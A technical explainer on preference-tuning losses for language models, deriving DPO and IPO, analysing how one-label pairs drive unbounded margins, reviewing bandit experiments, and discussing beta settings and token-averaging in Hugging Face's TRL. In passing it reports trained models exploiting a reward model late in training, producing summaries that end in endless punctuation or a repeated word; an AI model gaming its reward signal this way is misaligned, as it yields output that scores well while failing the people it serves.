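# Training language models on preferences without DPO: bounded losses and single-label losses

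## Preference data, the reference model and the DPO loss

In preference tuning, developers train a language model using judgements about responses. This stage usually comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers to instructions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify.

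Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known way to train a language model on preferences without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived its loss, the number that training tries to lower, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The loss needs only pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked better than the other. But plenty of feedback doesn't come in pairs, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on a website. And when each pair has only one judgement, DPO can push a model much further than the judgements justify. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) addresses the first problem by learning from single responses marked good or bad, and identity preference optimisation (IPO) addresses the second by giving each pair a finite target. Both reuse most of DPO's parts.

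### The policy and the reference model

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these, as Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

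Here $\pi$ is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses. In practice, people add the tokens' log-probabilities instead of multiplying their probabilities. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01, or a log-probability of −4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Every further token can only lower the sum, so an excellent long answer often has a far lower log-probability than a bad short one. The raw log-probability is therefore a poor guide to quality, and preference tuning relies instead on how it has changed.

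Changed from what? Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of example answers, token by token. Developers then make two copies of the resulting model. They train one further, as the policy, and freeze the other as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The log-ratio compares the two on a given response:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A log-ratio of +3 means the policy makes the response about 20 times as likely as the reference model does, and −2 means about a seventh as likely. At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero. The average log-ratio over responses the policy generates is the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

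The reference model should assign reasonably high probability to the training responses. Rafailov and colleagues used a public dialogue dataset whose responses came from an unknown model, so they first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred responses and used the result as the reference.

### What a preference label records

An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. The dataset stores the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). In some interfaces, annotators also rate how strong the preference is on a five- or eight-point scale, though Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this rating to a binary label before training.

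*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, treats such a label as one draw from a probability distribution. Some share of possible raters would prefer $y$ to $y'$, and the label gives the opinion of whichever rater was asked. Raters disagree often enough to matter. In Rafailov and colleagues' human study of summaries, two people agreed 65 per cent of the time when the competing summaries came from closely matched systems, and 87 per cent when one system was plainly worse.

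Suppose 80 per cent of raters would prefer one response in a pair to the other. With one label, the estimated preference is either 100 per cent or zero. Even three labels are unanimous about half the time. A preference is deterministic when every recorded label for the pair favours the same response. In a dataset with one label per pair, every preference is deterministic, even when raters would disagree.

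### Scores and the two-stage method

To get from comparisons to something a model can maximise, most methods assume that each response has a hidden score $s(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

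When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, a lead of 2 to 88 per cent, and a lead of about 4.6 to 99 per cent. No finite lead gives 100 per cent. The scores have no natural zero, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the differences between scores.

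The older method of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these scores in two stages. First, developers train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score, by lowering $-\log\sigma(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs. Then the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards those that score well. The objective of this second stage is

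$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[s(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy would learn to produce odd responses that the reward model scores too highly, or would collapse to a single high-scoring response.

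Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) successfully used this method to make InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their evaluators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the method is laborious because it requires training several models and generating new text throughout the second stage.

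DPO rests on the fact that this objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, one can rewrite the quantity to be maximised as

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities of $\pi^*$ add up to one. The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$: take the reference model and multiply the probability of each response by an amount that grows exponentially with its score.

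If a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with scores of 1 and 0, the best policy $\pi^*$ gives the better one a probability of 0.73 at $\beta=1$ and 0.99995 at $\beta=0.1$. For real prompts, nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write.

### From the optimal policy to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

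$$s(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\,r^*(x,y)+\log Z(x)\,\big]$$

where $r^*$ is the log-ratio of the optimal policy $\pi^*$. So a policy that is optimal for some score carries that score within it, as $\beta$ times its log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference the troublesome term cancels. Write $h=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$ for the margin, the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The probability of the recorded label becomes $\sigma(\beta h)$, and the DPO loss is its negative logarithm:

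$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h)$$

The DPO loss replaces the reward model with the quantity $\beta r$, called the implicit reward. The factor $\beta$, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, remains in the loss.

Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities. The ones below are invented.

| Response | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −42 | −45 | +3 |
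| Rejected | −50 | −48 | −2 |

The margin is 3 − (−2) = 5 nats. With $\beta=0.1$ the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.47, down from 0.69 before training, when the margin was zero. If the margin grew to 50, the loss would fall to 0.007, and it would keep falling as the margin grew further. The loss depends only on the margin, so log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same loss, even though the preferred response has then become less likely than it was before training.

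Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. The weight is largest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that some weighting of this kind is necessary. An unweighted baseline, which pushed one probability up and the other down, produced summaries that ended in the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

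The DPO paper's default settings were $\beta=0.1$, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, reached gradually over 150 steps; for summarisation, it used $\beta=0.5$. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat the human-written reference summaries about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58 per cent of comparisons. The models had at most six billion parameters, and $\beta$ was hardly tuned. Lambert reports that several later comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO. He still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO or one of its relatives, because they are much simpler to run. Because the reference model never changes, developers can also compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which cuts peak memory by about half.

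Part of the gap may come from the data. DPO in its original form trains offline, on a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. In online training, the current policy generates new responses, and a person or a model judges them. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes preference data collected once from data collected adaptively. PPO is online, and DPO can be too if someone keeps sampling and labelling new pairs. Training on offline pairs can target errors in responses the policy would never generate, without correcting the errors it actually makes.

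It is less clear than it once seemed how much it matters whether the responses come from the model being trained. Lambert recounts that the team behind Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, made sure that some of the responses did. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, instead used preferred responses from a large Qwen 3 model and rejected ones from a very small one, on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses.

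### What DPO requires, and where to look when the data fall short

DPO needs two responses to each prompt and a judgment of which is better. Both responses must share a prompt because $Z(x)$ cancels only in that case, so a good answer to one question and a bad answer to another do not make a usable pair. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that this requirement is expensive to meet because comparisons are scarce, while signals of approval or disapproval are cheaper and faster to collect.

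The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preferences behave like differences of scores, which is not always true. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, but the loss can still be computed. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimal policy even when the Bradley-Terry model is false, provided that some finite set of scores fits the data best. In this example, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, which seems reasonable because they are tied.

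The proviso is where the trouble lies. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers the first response of a pair, and let $h$ be the margin in its favour. Averaged over raters, the DPO loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

If the chosen response is preferred with probability $p$, the expected DPO loss is lowest at a margin of $h=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 13.9 nats for $p=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$. A preference pair with a single label is treated as $p=1$, and the loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. In a real run, the learning rate and the number of steps end up limiting the margin, which $\beta$ was supposed to do.

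The table gives a first choice for each kind of feedback. Many losses have been published, but Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

| Feedback in hand | What it contains | Loss to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with one label each | The direction of a preference; every pair looks deterministic | DPO as a baseline; IPO or another paired loss that limits the pull of a label if the policy drifts too far |
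| Pairs with repeated labels | An estimate of the share of raters on each side | A paired loss that uses the share itself, as in the formula above; a bounded loss where the labels are few or unanimous |
| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on one response, with nothing to compare it to | KTO or another loss on single labels |
| Numerical scores | A verdict and its strength | A loss that takes the score as its target; or DPO, after pairing a higher-scored response with a lower-scored one to the same prompt, which discards the size of the gap |

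## Training on pairs with a bounded objective: IPO

It helps to count how many labels each pair has, often just one, before choosing a loss for paired data. Some datasets have one row per annotator, so you can count the labels by grouping rows that share a prompt and the same two responses, in either order. Others have only a majority vote, which hides any disagreement unless the publisher also released the individual votes.

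Repeated labels help, but a handful may not be enough, because training treats a pair as deterministic whenever all its labels agree. Suppose 80 per cent of raters would prefer one response to the other. Five labels will all agree about a third of the time, and ten labels about a tenth of the time. If 95 per cent would prefer it, ten labels will all agree 60 per cent of the time.

### Why β cannot hold back a one-sided pair

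As the previous section showed, the DPO loss on a one-sided pair keeps falling as the margin $h$ grows. If even one label in a hundred favored the other response, the loss would have a minimum, at a margin of 46 nats for $\beta=0.1$. When all the labels agree, a larger $\beta$ only makes the loss flatten out at a smaller margin. A run of a given length may then end at a smaller margin, but the loss still has no minimum.

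Azar and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the formula for the optimal policy. The optimal margin is the difference in scores divided by $\beta$. Since a 100 per cent preference requires an infinite difference, the margin is infinite at any $\beta$. The optimal policy therefore gives the rejected response a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty is.

When each pair has only one label, DPO pushes the probability of the rejected response towards zero for every pair. In the example where 80 per cent of raters prefer one response, the rejected response is the minority's choice four times out of five and the majority's favourite one time in five.

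The older two-stage method learns from the same labels but avoids this problem. Azar and colleagues explain that developers never fit the reward model perfectly. Its ideal scores would be infinite too, but regularisation keeps them finite, and the second stage then applies the KL penalty to these finite scores. DPO lacks this safeguard because it has no separate reward model to underfit. In the two-stage method, if the preferred response scores 2 higher than the other, the best policy has a margin of 20 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 2 nats at $\beta=1$, so $\beta$ works as intended.

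This explanation is plausible, but Azar and colleagues ran no experiment to test it, and it treats each pair as separate. A neural network uses the same weights for every pair, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can hold down its margins, whether the network is a policy trained with DPO or a reward model. How much this limits the margins depends on how easily the network can memorise individual pairs, and large models can memorise a lot. In *Zephyr*, a 2023 paper on a chat model with seven billion parameters, the model ranked every training pair correctly after one epoch (one pass through the data) of DPO. Surprisingly, this didn't hurt its performance on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat questions. However, a perfect ranking only shows that every margin was positive, not how large it was.

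### An objective without infinite rewards

To get rid of the infinity, Azar and colleagues start from a more general objective. Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and let $\Psi$ (psi) be any function that never decreases as its input rises. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

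The first term takes a response $y$ from the policy and a rival $y'$ from $\mu$, finds the share of raters who would prefer $y$, and uses $\Psi$ to convert that share into a value. The second is the usual KL penalty. (The IPO paper writes $\tau$ for $\beta$.) Averaged over rivals, the value of a response is

$$g(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]$$

The quantity $g(y)$ replaces the score in the RLHF objective, so the solution has the same form as before, with $\pi^*(y)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{g(y)/\beta}$.

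If the Bradley-Terry model holds, setting $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds of the preference, gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. Under that model, the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$ are $s(y)-s(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $s(y)$ minus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the optimal policy.

Measuring value in log-odds makes near-certainty very valuable. Raising a preference probability from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.41 to the value, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3, more than five times as much for less than a tenth of the improvement. Reaching 100 per cent has infinite value, so no finite KL penalty can outweigh it.

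IPO instead uses the identity function, $\Psi(q)=q$. Raising a preference probability by one percentage point then adds the same amount to the objective anywhere on the scale, and $g(y)$ becomes the response's win rate, the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random response drawn from $\mu$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the optimal margin between two responses can't exceed $1/\beta$, or 10 nats at $\beta=0.1$. Other bounded functions would also keep the optimum finite, but the identity leads to a particularly simple loss.

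Win rates exist even when preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), so IPO doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. But a response's win rate depends on the responses it is compared with, so a mediocre response can have a high win rate if $\mu$ mostly produces bad ones.

### From win rates to single labels

One could train a model to predict win rates and then use reinforcement learning to maximise them, but this would bring back the work that DPO avoids. Azar and colleagues instead turn the formula for the optimal policy into a set of equations. For any two responses, dividing $\pi^*(y)$ by $\pi^*(y')$ cancels the normalising constant. Taking logarithms then gives the optimal margin:

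$$h^*(y,y')=\frac{g(y)-g(y')}{\beta}$$

The task is now a root-finding problem, which means finding a policy for which the two sides of the equation are equal for every pair. Squaring the difference between the two sides and averaging over pairs turns this into a loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h(y,y')-\frac{g(y)-g(y')}{\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

Nobody knows the win rates, however. Estimating one would mean comparing a response with many rivals, and a typical dataset compares it with only one. So the practical version of the loss replaces the difference in win rates with a single label $I$, which is 1 if the rater preferred $y$ and 0 otherwise:

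$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h(y,y')-\frac{I}{\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

Replacing the difference in win rates with the label is correct only on average over all pairs, not for each individual pair. For two evenly matched responses, for example, the label averages 0.5, while the difference in win rates may well be zero. The replacement works on average because the margin is a difference between two log-ratios, $h=r(y)-r(y')$, each of which involves only one response.

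To see why, expand the two squares. Both contain the same $h^2$, and the squared targets don't depend on the policy, so the only terms that could differ are the products of the margin and the target. Start with the product $hI$, which equals $r(y)I-r(y')I$. If $y$ is fixed and the rival varies, $I$ averages to the win rate $g(y)$. If $y'$ is fixed and $y$ varies, it averages to $1-g(y')$. Since both responses come from the same distribution, one can rename $y'$ as $y$ in the second part:

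$$\mathbb{E}[hI]=\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)g(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\big(1-g(y)\big)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(2g(y)-1)\,r(y)\big]$$

The corresponding product with the true win rates is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))(g(y)-g(y'))\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}[r(y)g(y)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[r(y)]\,\mathbb{E}[g(y)]$$

Responses from $\mu$ beat other responses from $\mu$ half the time on average, so $\mathbb{E}[g(y)]=\tfrac12$ and the result is again $\mathbb{E}[(2g(y)-1)\,r(y)]$. The two losses differ only by a constant, so the same policy minimises both.

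The proof requires the two responses to be independent draws from the same distribution. Pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's answer, as the Olmo 3 team did, breaks this condition. The loss still gives each pair a finite target, but the policy that minimizes it will generally differ from the one in the derivation.

A final step simplifies the loss. Each labelled pair can count twice, once in each order. With the preferred response first, the label is 1 and the squared error is $(h-1/\beta)^2$. With the rejected response first, the label is 0, the margin changes sign, and the squared error is $h^2$. Using both orders reduces the noise in the loss, and their average is, up to a constant,

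$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The published formula has an extra factor of $\beta$ in front, which changes the size of the loss but not the best margin.

The algorithm is therefore almost the same as DPO. The policy starts equal to the reference model. Each training step computes the same four log-probabilities for each pair, finds the margin, and takes a gradient step to bring it towards $1/(2\beta)$. In the previous section's invented example, the margin was 5 nats, which is IPO's target at $\beta=0.1$, so the pair's loss and gradient are zero. If training on other pairs pushed the margin to 8 nats, the IPO loss would pull it back, whereas DPO would keep widening it.

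### What the target does to a divided preference

Now suppose a share $p$ of the labels for a pair favours one response, and $h$ is the margin in its favour. The average IPO loss is

$$p\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+(1-p)\left(h+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

which is lowest at $h=\frac{2p-1}{2\beta}$. For DPO, the best margin is $\frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. At $\beta=0.1$, these formulas give:

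| Share preferring the response | Best margin under IPO (nats) | Best margin under DPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 13.9 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 46 |
| 1 | 5 | Infinite |

A margin of 3 nats multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by 20, compared with the reference model, and a margin of 13.9 nats multiplies them by about a million. Mistaking a 99 per cent preference for a 100 per cent one changes the margin by only 0.1 nats under IPO, but under DPO it removes the upper limit on the margin.

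The table also shows that IPO is stricter than DPO at the same $\beta$. For a nearly even split, IPO's best margin is about a quarter of DPO's, and the gap widens as the split becomes more lopsided. Switching from DPO to IPO without changing $\beta$ therefore also holds the policy much closer to the reference model, so comparing the two at a single shared $\beta$ gives only weak evidence about which loss is better.

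IPO also can't distinguish, from a single label, a preference held by 80 per cent of raters from one held by all of them. Either way, the target is a margin of 5 nats for the response the label favours. The 3-nat margin emerges only when labels conflict, with four at +5 for every one at −5. This can happen within a pair that has several labels, or across similar pairs that the network treats alike. If the network memorises each pair separately, every pair moves towards its own +5 or −5, so IPO limits the damage from a misleading label but doesn't correct it.

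### Tests on problems without language

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandits, which are problems with no prompt and a fixed set of actions in place of responses. The policy had one adjustable number per action, and a softmax converted these numbers into probabilities.

The first test had three actions and one label per pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. The actions started out equally likely. The researchers trained each loss for 18,000 steps with Adam, using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine labels. Results barely varied across ten random seeds. With DPO, the probability of A went to 1 at every $\beta$. With IPO, the result depended on $\beta$, and a strong penalty kept the policy from putting all its probability on A.

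We can calculate the policy IPO should reach. All three pairs have the same target margin, $1/(2\beta)$, but no policy can meet all three, because A's margin over C is the sum of A's margin over B and B's margin over C. The loss is lowest when the two smaller margins are two-thirds of the target and the larger one is four-thirds. At $\beta=1$, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. At $\beta=0.1$, A's probability is 0.96, so IPO can also produce a lopsided policy if $\beta$ is low enough.

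Conversely, DPO pushes the probability of an action that never wins to zero. Azar and colleagues point out that this is the more common problem in practice. When there are many possible responses and few labels, most responses appear only once or twice, and many never win. They report a second three-action test in which DPO eliminates such an action and IPO doesn't. However, the dataset printed in the paper can't have produced this result. It has one label in each direction between A and B and none involving C, so neither loss would have moved C's probability from its starting point.

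In a larger test, raters were indifferent between all 1,000 actions, so the correct policy was to keep every action equally likely. The researchers drew 1,000 random labels. Each action appeared in two comparisons on average, so by chance about 230 actions would have only wins and about 230 only losses. DPO concentrated the probability on a few of the winners and pushed the probability of losers down to around $e^{-57}$, and raising $\beta$ made little difference. IPO also failed at low $\beta$, but its policy became nearly uniform as $\beta$ rose. In a version with 100 actions and between 100 and 1,000 labels, both methods approached the correct policy as the number of labels grew, but IPO needed only a fraction as many.

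This test's design favours IPO because the reference policy was already correct, so the method that changed it least was bound to do best. A harder test would mix some real preferences in with the noise, to see whether a $\beta$ high enough to suppress the noise also suppresses learning from the real preferences.

The last bandit experiment used partly cyclic preferences. Each cell in this table gives the share of raters who prefer the row action to the column action.

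| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Azar and colleagues compared IPO and DPO on four options. A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, while D usually beats all three. They report that at $\beta=0.1$, IPO chose D and DPO chose A. They attribute DPO's choice to A being preferred to B 99 per cent of the time.

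That explanation doesn't seem sufficient. If raters compare every pair equally often and the loss uses the true shares, DPO's best policy also ranks the actions by average win rate. This is because, at the minimum of the loss, each action's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and an action with a higher fitted score always has more predicted wins. DPO should therefore prefer D to A by about 8.5 nats at $\beta=0.1$, compared with 1.9 nats for IPO. The reported win for A probably reflects which labels the researchers sampled, or some other detail of the run, so the experiment is weak evidence that the two losses generally choose different winners. The difference in margin size is much better supported because it follows from the formulas.

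Azar and colleagues did not train a language model, leaving that to future work. Their paper shows what goes wrong with DPO in small problems and that IPO fixes it there. It doesn't show how often this failure matters when a neural network has to generalise across thousands of prompts.

### When responses are missing from the data

The paper proves that the IPO loss has exactly one minimum, the optimal policy, if $\mu$ can produce every response that the reference model can and the policy is limited to those same responses. In the proof, each response has its own adjustable number, as in the bandits. The loss is a bowl-shaped quadratic function of these numbers, so it has no false minima. Adding the same amount to every number is the only change that leaves the loss the same, and it doesn't change the policy.

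If the condition on $\mu$ fails, more than one policy can minimise the loss. Suppose there are three possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, but the dataset compares only the first two. If every rater prefers the first, then at $\beta=0.1$ the loss is lowest when the first response is about 148 times as likely as the second. The loss doesn't constrain the third response's probability, so a policy that gives it 1 per cent and another that gives it 99 per cent can both reach the minimum.

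With real prompts, almost every response the model could write is missing from the data, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply. What happens to the missing responses depends on the network and the optimiser. IPO's finite target for every margin in the dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence, which depends on the responses the policy itself generates. DPO has the same weakness because its loss also depends only on the margin. For the same reason, neither loss prevents the preferred response from becoming less likely, which is worth checking separately during a run.

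Some evidence suggests that IPO can make the gap between the likelihoods of better and worse responses too large in language models. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that excessively large gaps can reduce a model's win probability, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 training steps. IPO's finite target won't prevent this if $\beta$ sets it too high.

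### Setting β and reading the logs

TRL, a widely used library from Hugging Face, includes IPO in its DPO trainer as `loss_type="ipo"`. According to the *DPO Trainer* documentation, the `beta` setting is the $\tau$ of the IPO paper. It defaults to 0.1, and the learning rate defaults to $10^{-6}$.

A separate page in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* suggests reproducing the IPO paper with batches of 90 and a learning rate of $10^{-2}$. These settings come from the 1,000-action bandit experiment, where the policy was just a list of 1,000 numbers. The learning rate is 10,000 times the trainer's default and too high for fine-tuning a language model.

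$\beta$ is easiest to understand through the target margin. If the loss uses whole-response log-probabilities, the target is 50 nats at $\beta=0.01$, 5 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.5 nats at $\beta=1$. An older version of the documentation describes $\beta$ as the reciprocal of the target, which would make the target twice as large as it actually is.

The target also makes the logs easier to interpret. The trainer records the average of $\beta h$ as `rewards/margins`, and IPO's target in these units is always 0.5, because $\beta\times\frac{1}{2\beta}=\frac12$. An average of 0.5 on the training pairs means that the policy has reached the target on average, though individual pairs may still be well above or below it. DPO has no equivalent target on one-sided pairs.

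The loss is less useful for comparing runs because its starting value depends on $\beta$. The margin is zero at the start of training, so the IPO loss starts at $1/(4\beta^2)$, which is 25 at $\beta=0.1$ and 2,500 at $\beta=0.01$. The DPO loss starts at 0.69 for any $\beta$. An IPO run at $\beta=0.1$ that starts at 2.5 is probably using the published formula with the extra factor of $\beta$.

Without that factor, IPO's gradients are also much larger at first. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss initially changes by 10 for each nat of margin, compared with 0.05 for DPO. TRL scales down any gradient whose overall size exceeds 1.0, and IPO will reach this limit far more often. The scaling isn't necessarily harmful, but the logged gradient size is worth watching when choosing a learning rate.

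### Whether to sum or average over tokens

Everything so far has used the log-probability of a whole response, which is the sum over its tokens. Some implementations divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, giving the margin

$$\bar h=\frac{r(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{r(y_l)}{|y_l|}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens. The target is still $1/(2\beta)$, but it is now in nats per token, so the same $\beta$ means something completely different. For two responses of 100 tokens each, $\beta=0.1$ allows a total margin of 5 nats with sums and 500 nats with averages. To get the same limit with averages, $\beta$ would have to be 10.

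With the default $\beta$, the averaged IPO loss has a target of 5 nats per token. This bounds the objective in theory, but the target is so high that it hardly limits training in practice. The preferred response can contribute only a little, because no probability can exceed 1. If the reference model gives its tokens an average log-probability of −1, it can gain at most 1 nat per token. The rejected response would have to supply the other 4 nats, which would make its tokens, on average, about one-fiftieth as likely as before. Most runs would end long before the tokens became that unlikely.

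The original paper doesn't specify whether to sum or average log-likelihoods over tokens. Its formulas contain whole-response probabilities, which implies sums, but it treats responses as bandit actions, which aren't divided into tokens. In its 2024 documentation for version 0.9.4 of the *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face wrote that the IPO loss averages over tokens "as per the paper", while DPO sums. The paper contains no such instruction. In *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) confirm that it never discussed the question, and their co-authors include Azar, the IPO paper's first author. The implementation also changed early on, and Argilla told readers of its explainer series, *RLHF and alternatives*, to use the development version of TRL for IPO because of a discrepancy.

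Averaging has a theoretical justification. Grinsztajn and colleagues first convert the reference model into a length-normalised version, in which the probability of each response is proportional to the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They then solve the usual KL-penalised problem relative to this version and convert the solution back. The result is the same loss as before, with each log-ratio divided by the response's length. Averaging therefore changes the problem being solved. The KL penalty now keeps the length-normalised policy close to the length-normalised reference model, and Azar and colleagues' result about the optimal policy no longer applies to the original distributions.

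Grinsztajn and colleagues also compared the two versions on summaries of Reddit posts, using Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. They trained for two epochs and tried five values of $\beta$ for each loss. These values gave the highest final scores:

| Loss | Best β with sums | Best β with averages |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 |
| IPO | 0.01 | 0.3 |

For both losses, the best $\beta$ was 30 times higher when log-probabilities were averaged over tokens than when they were summed. This roughly matches the length of the summaries, about 35 to 70 tokens. IPO's best target margin was 50 nats with sums and 1.7 nats per token with averages. For a 40-token summary, the latter comes to about 67 nats in total, which is close to the target with sums.

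With sums, IPO's best $\beta$ was also a tenth of DPO's. The resulting target of 50 nats is a loose limit, slightly larger than the margin DPO would choose at $\beta=0.1$ for a 99 per cent preference. The low $\beta$ may have worked best partly because the researchers used one reward model both to rank the training pairs and to score the results, so the labels always matched that model's preferences. A higher $\beta$ might work better with noisy human labels, which are the main reason to use IPO.

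At the best values of $\beta$, scores rose more slowly at first with averaging but reached a higher peak, and both versions then settled at similar levels. Late in training, the models learned to exploit the reward model under every method, and more so with averaging, where some summaries ended in endless punctuation. Over the first one and a half epochs, before this became a problem, averaging gave higher scores for summaries of the same length. The researchers suggested that averaging might also make a good $\beta$ easier to carry over to other datasets, but they had no evidence for this.

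DPO can also use an averaged loss. BrownianNotion (2026) proposed adding one to TRL in *Add length-normalized sigmoid loss type to DPO trainer*, noting that the Tülu 3 and OLMo models used this form. The current trainer offers it under a separate name, `sigmoid_norm`. IPO still has only one name, and the current documentation doesn't specify whether it sums or averages, so users have to check the installed version's code.

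A single pair is enough to confirm whether an implementation sums or averages log-ratios over tokens, as long as the policy already differs from the reference model, because the margin is zero either way at the start of training. Suppose the responses in the previous section's invented pair, with log-ratios of +3 and −2, have 40 and 50 tokens. At $\beta=0.1$, an implementation that sums gives a loss of exactly zero, while one that averages has a margin of 0.115 nats per token and a loss of about 23.9.

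## Other paired losses that limit the pull of a label

IPO's squared error is one way to turn a margin into a loss, and there are many others. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write a whole family of paired losses as

$$\mathcal{L}=f(z),\qquad z=\beta h$$

where $h$ is the margin. The function $f$ must slope downwards at zero, so that training starts by favouring the preferred response. Predicting which of two responses a rater chose is a yes-or-no classification problem, and statisticians have studied suitable functions for decades. The logistic function $\log(1+e^{-z})$ gives DPO, and a squared error gives IPO. The hinge function $\max(0,1-z)$, borrowed from support vector machines, gives SLiC, a 2023 method that also includes a supervised fine-tuning term.

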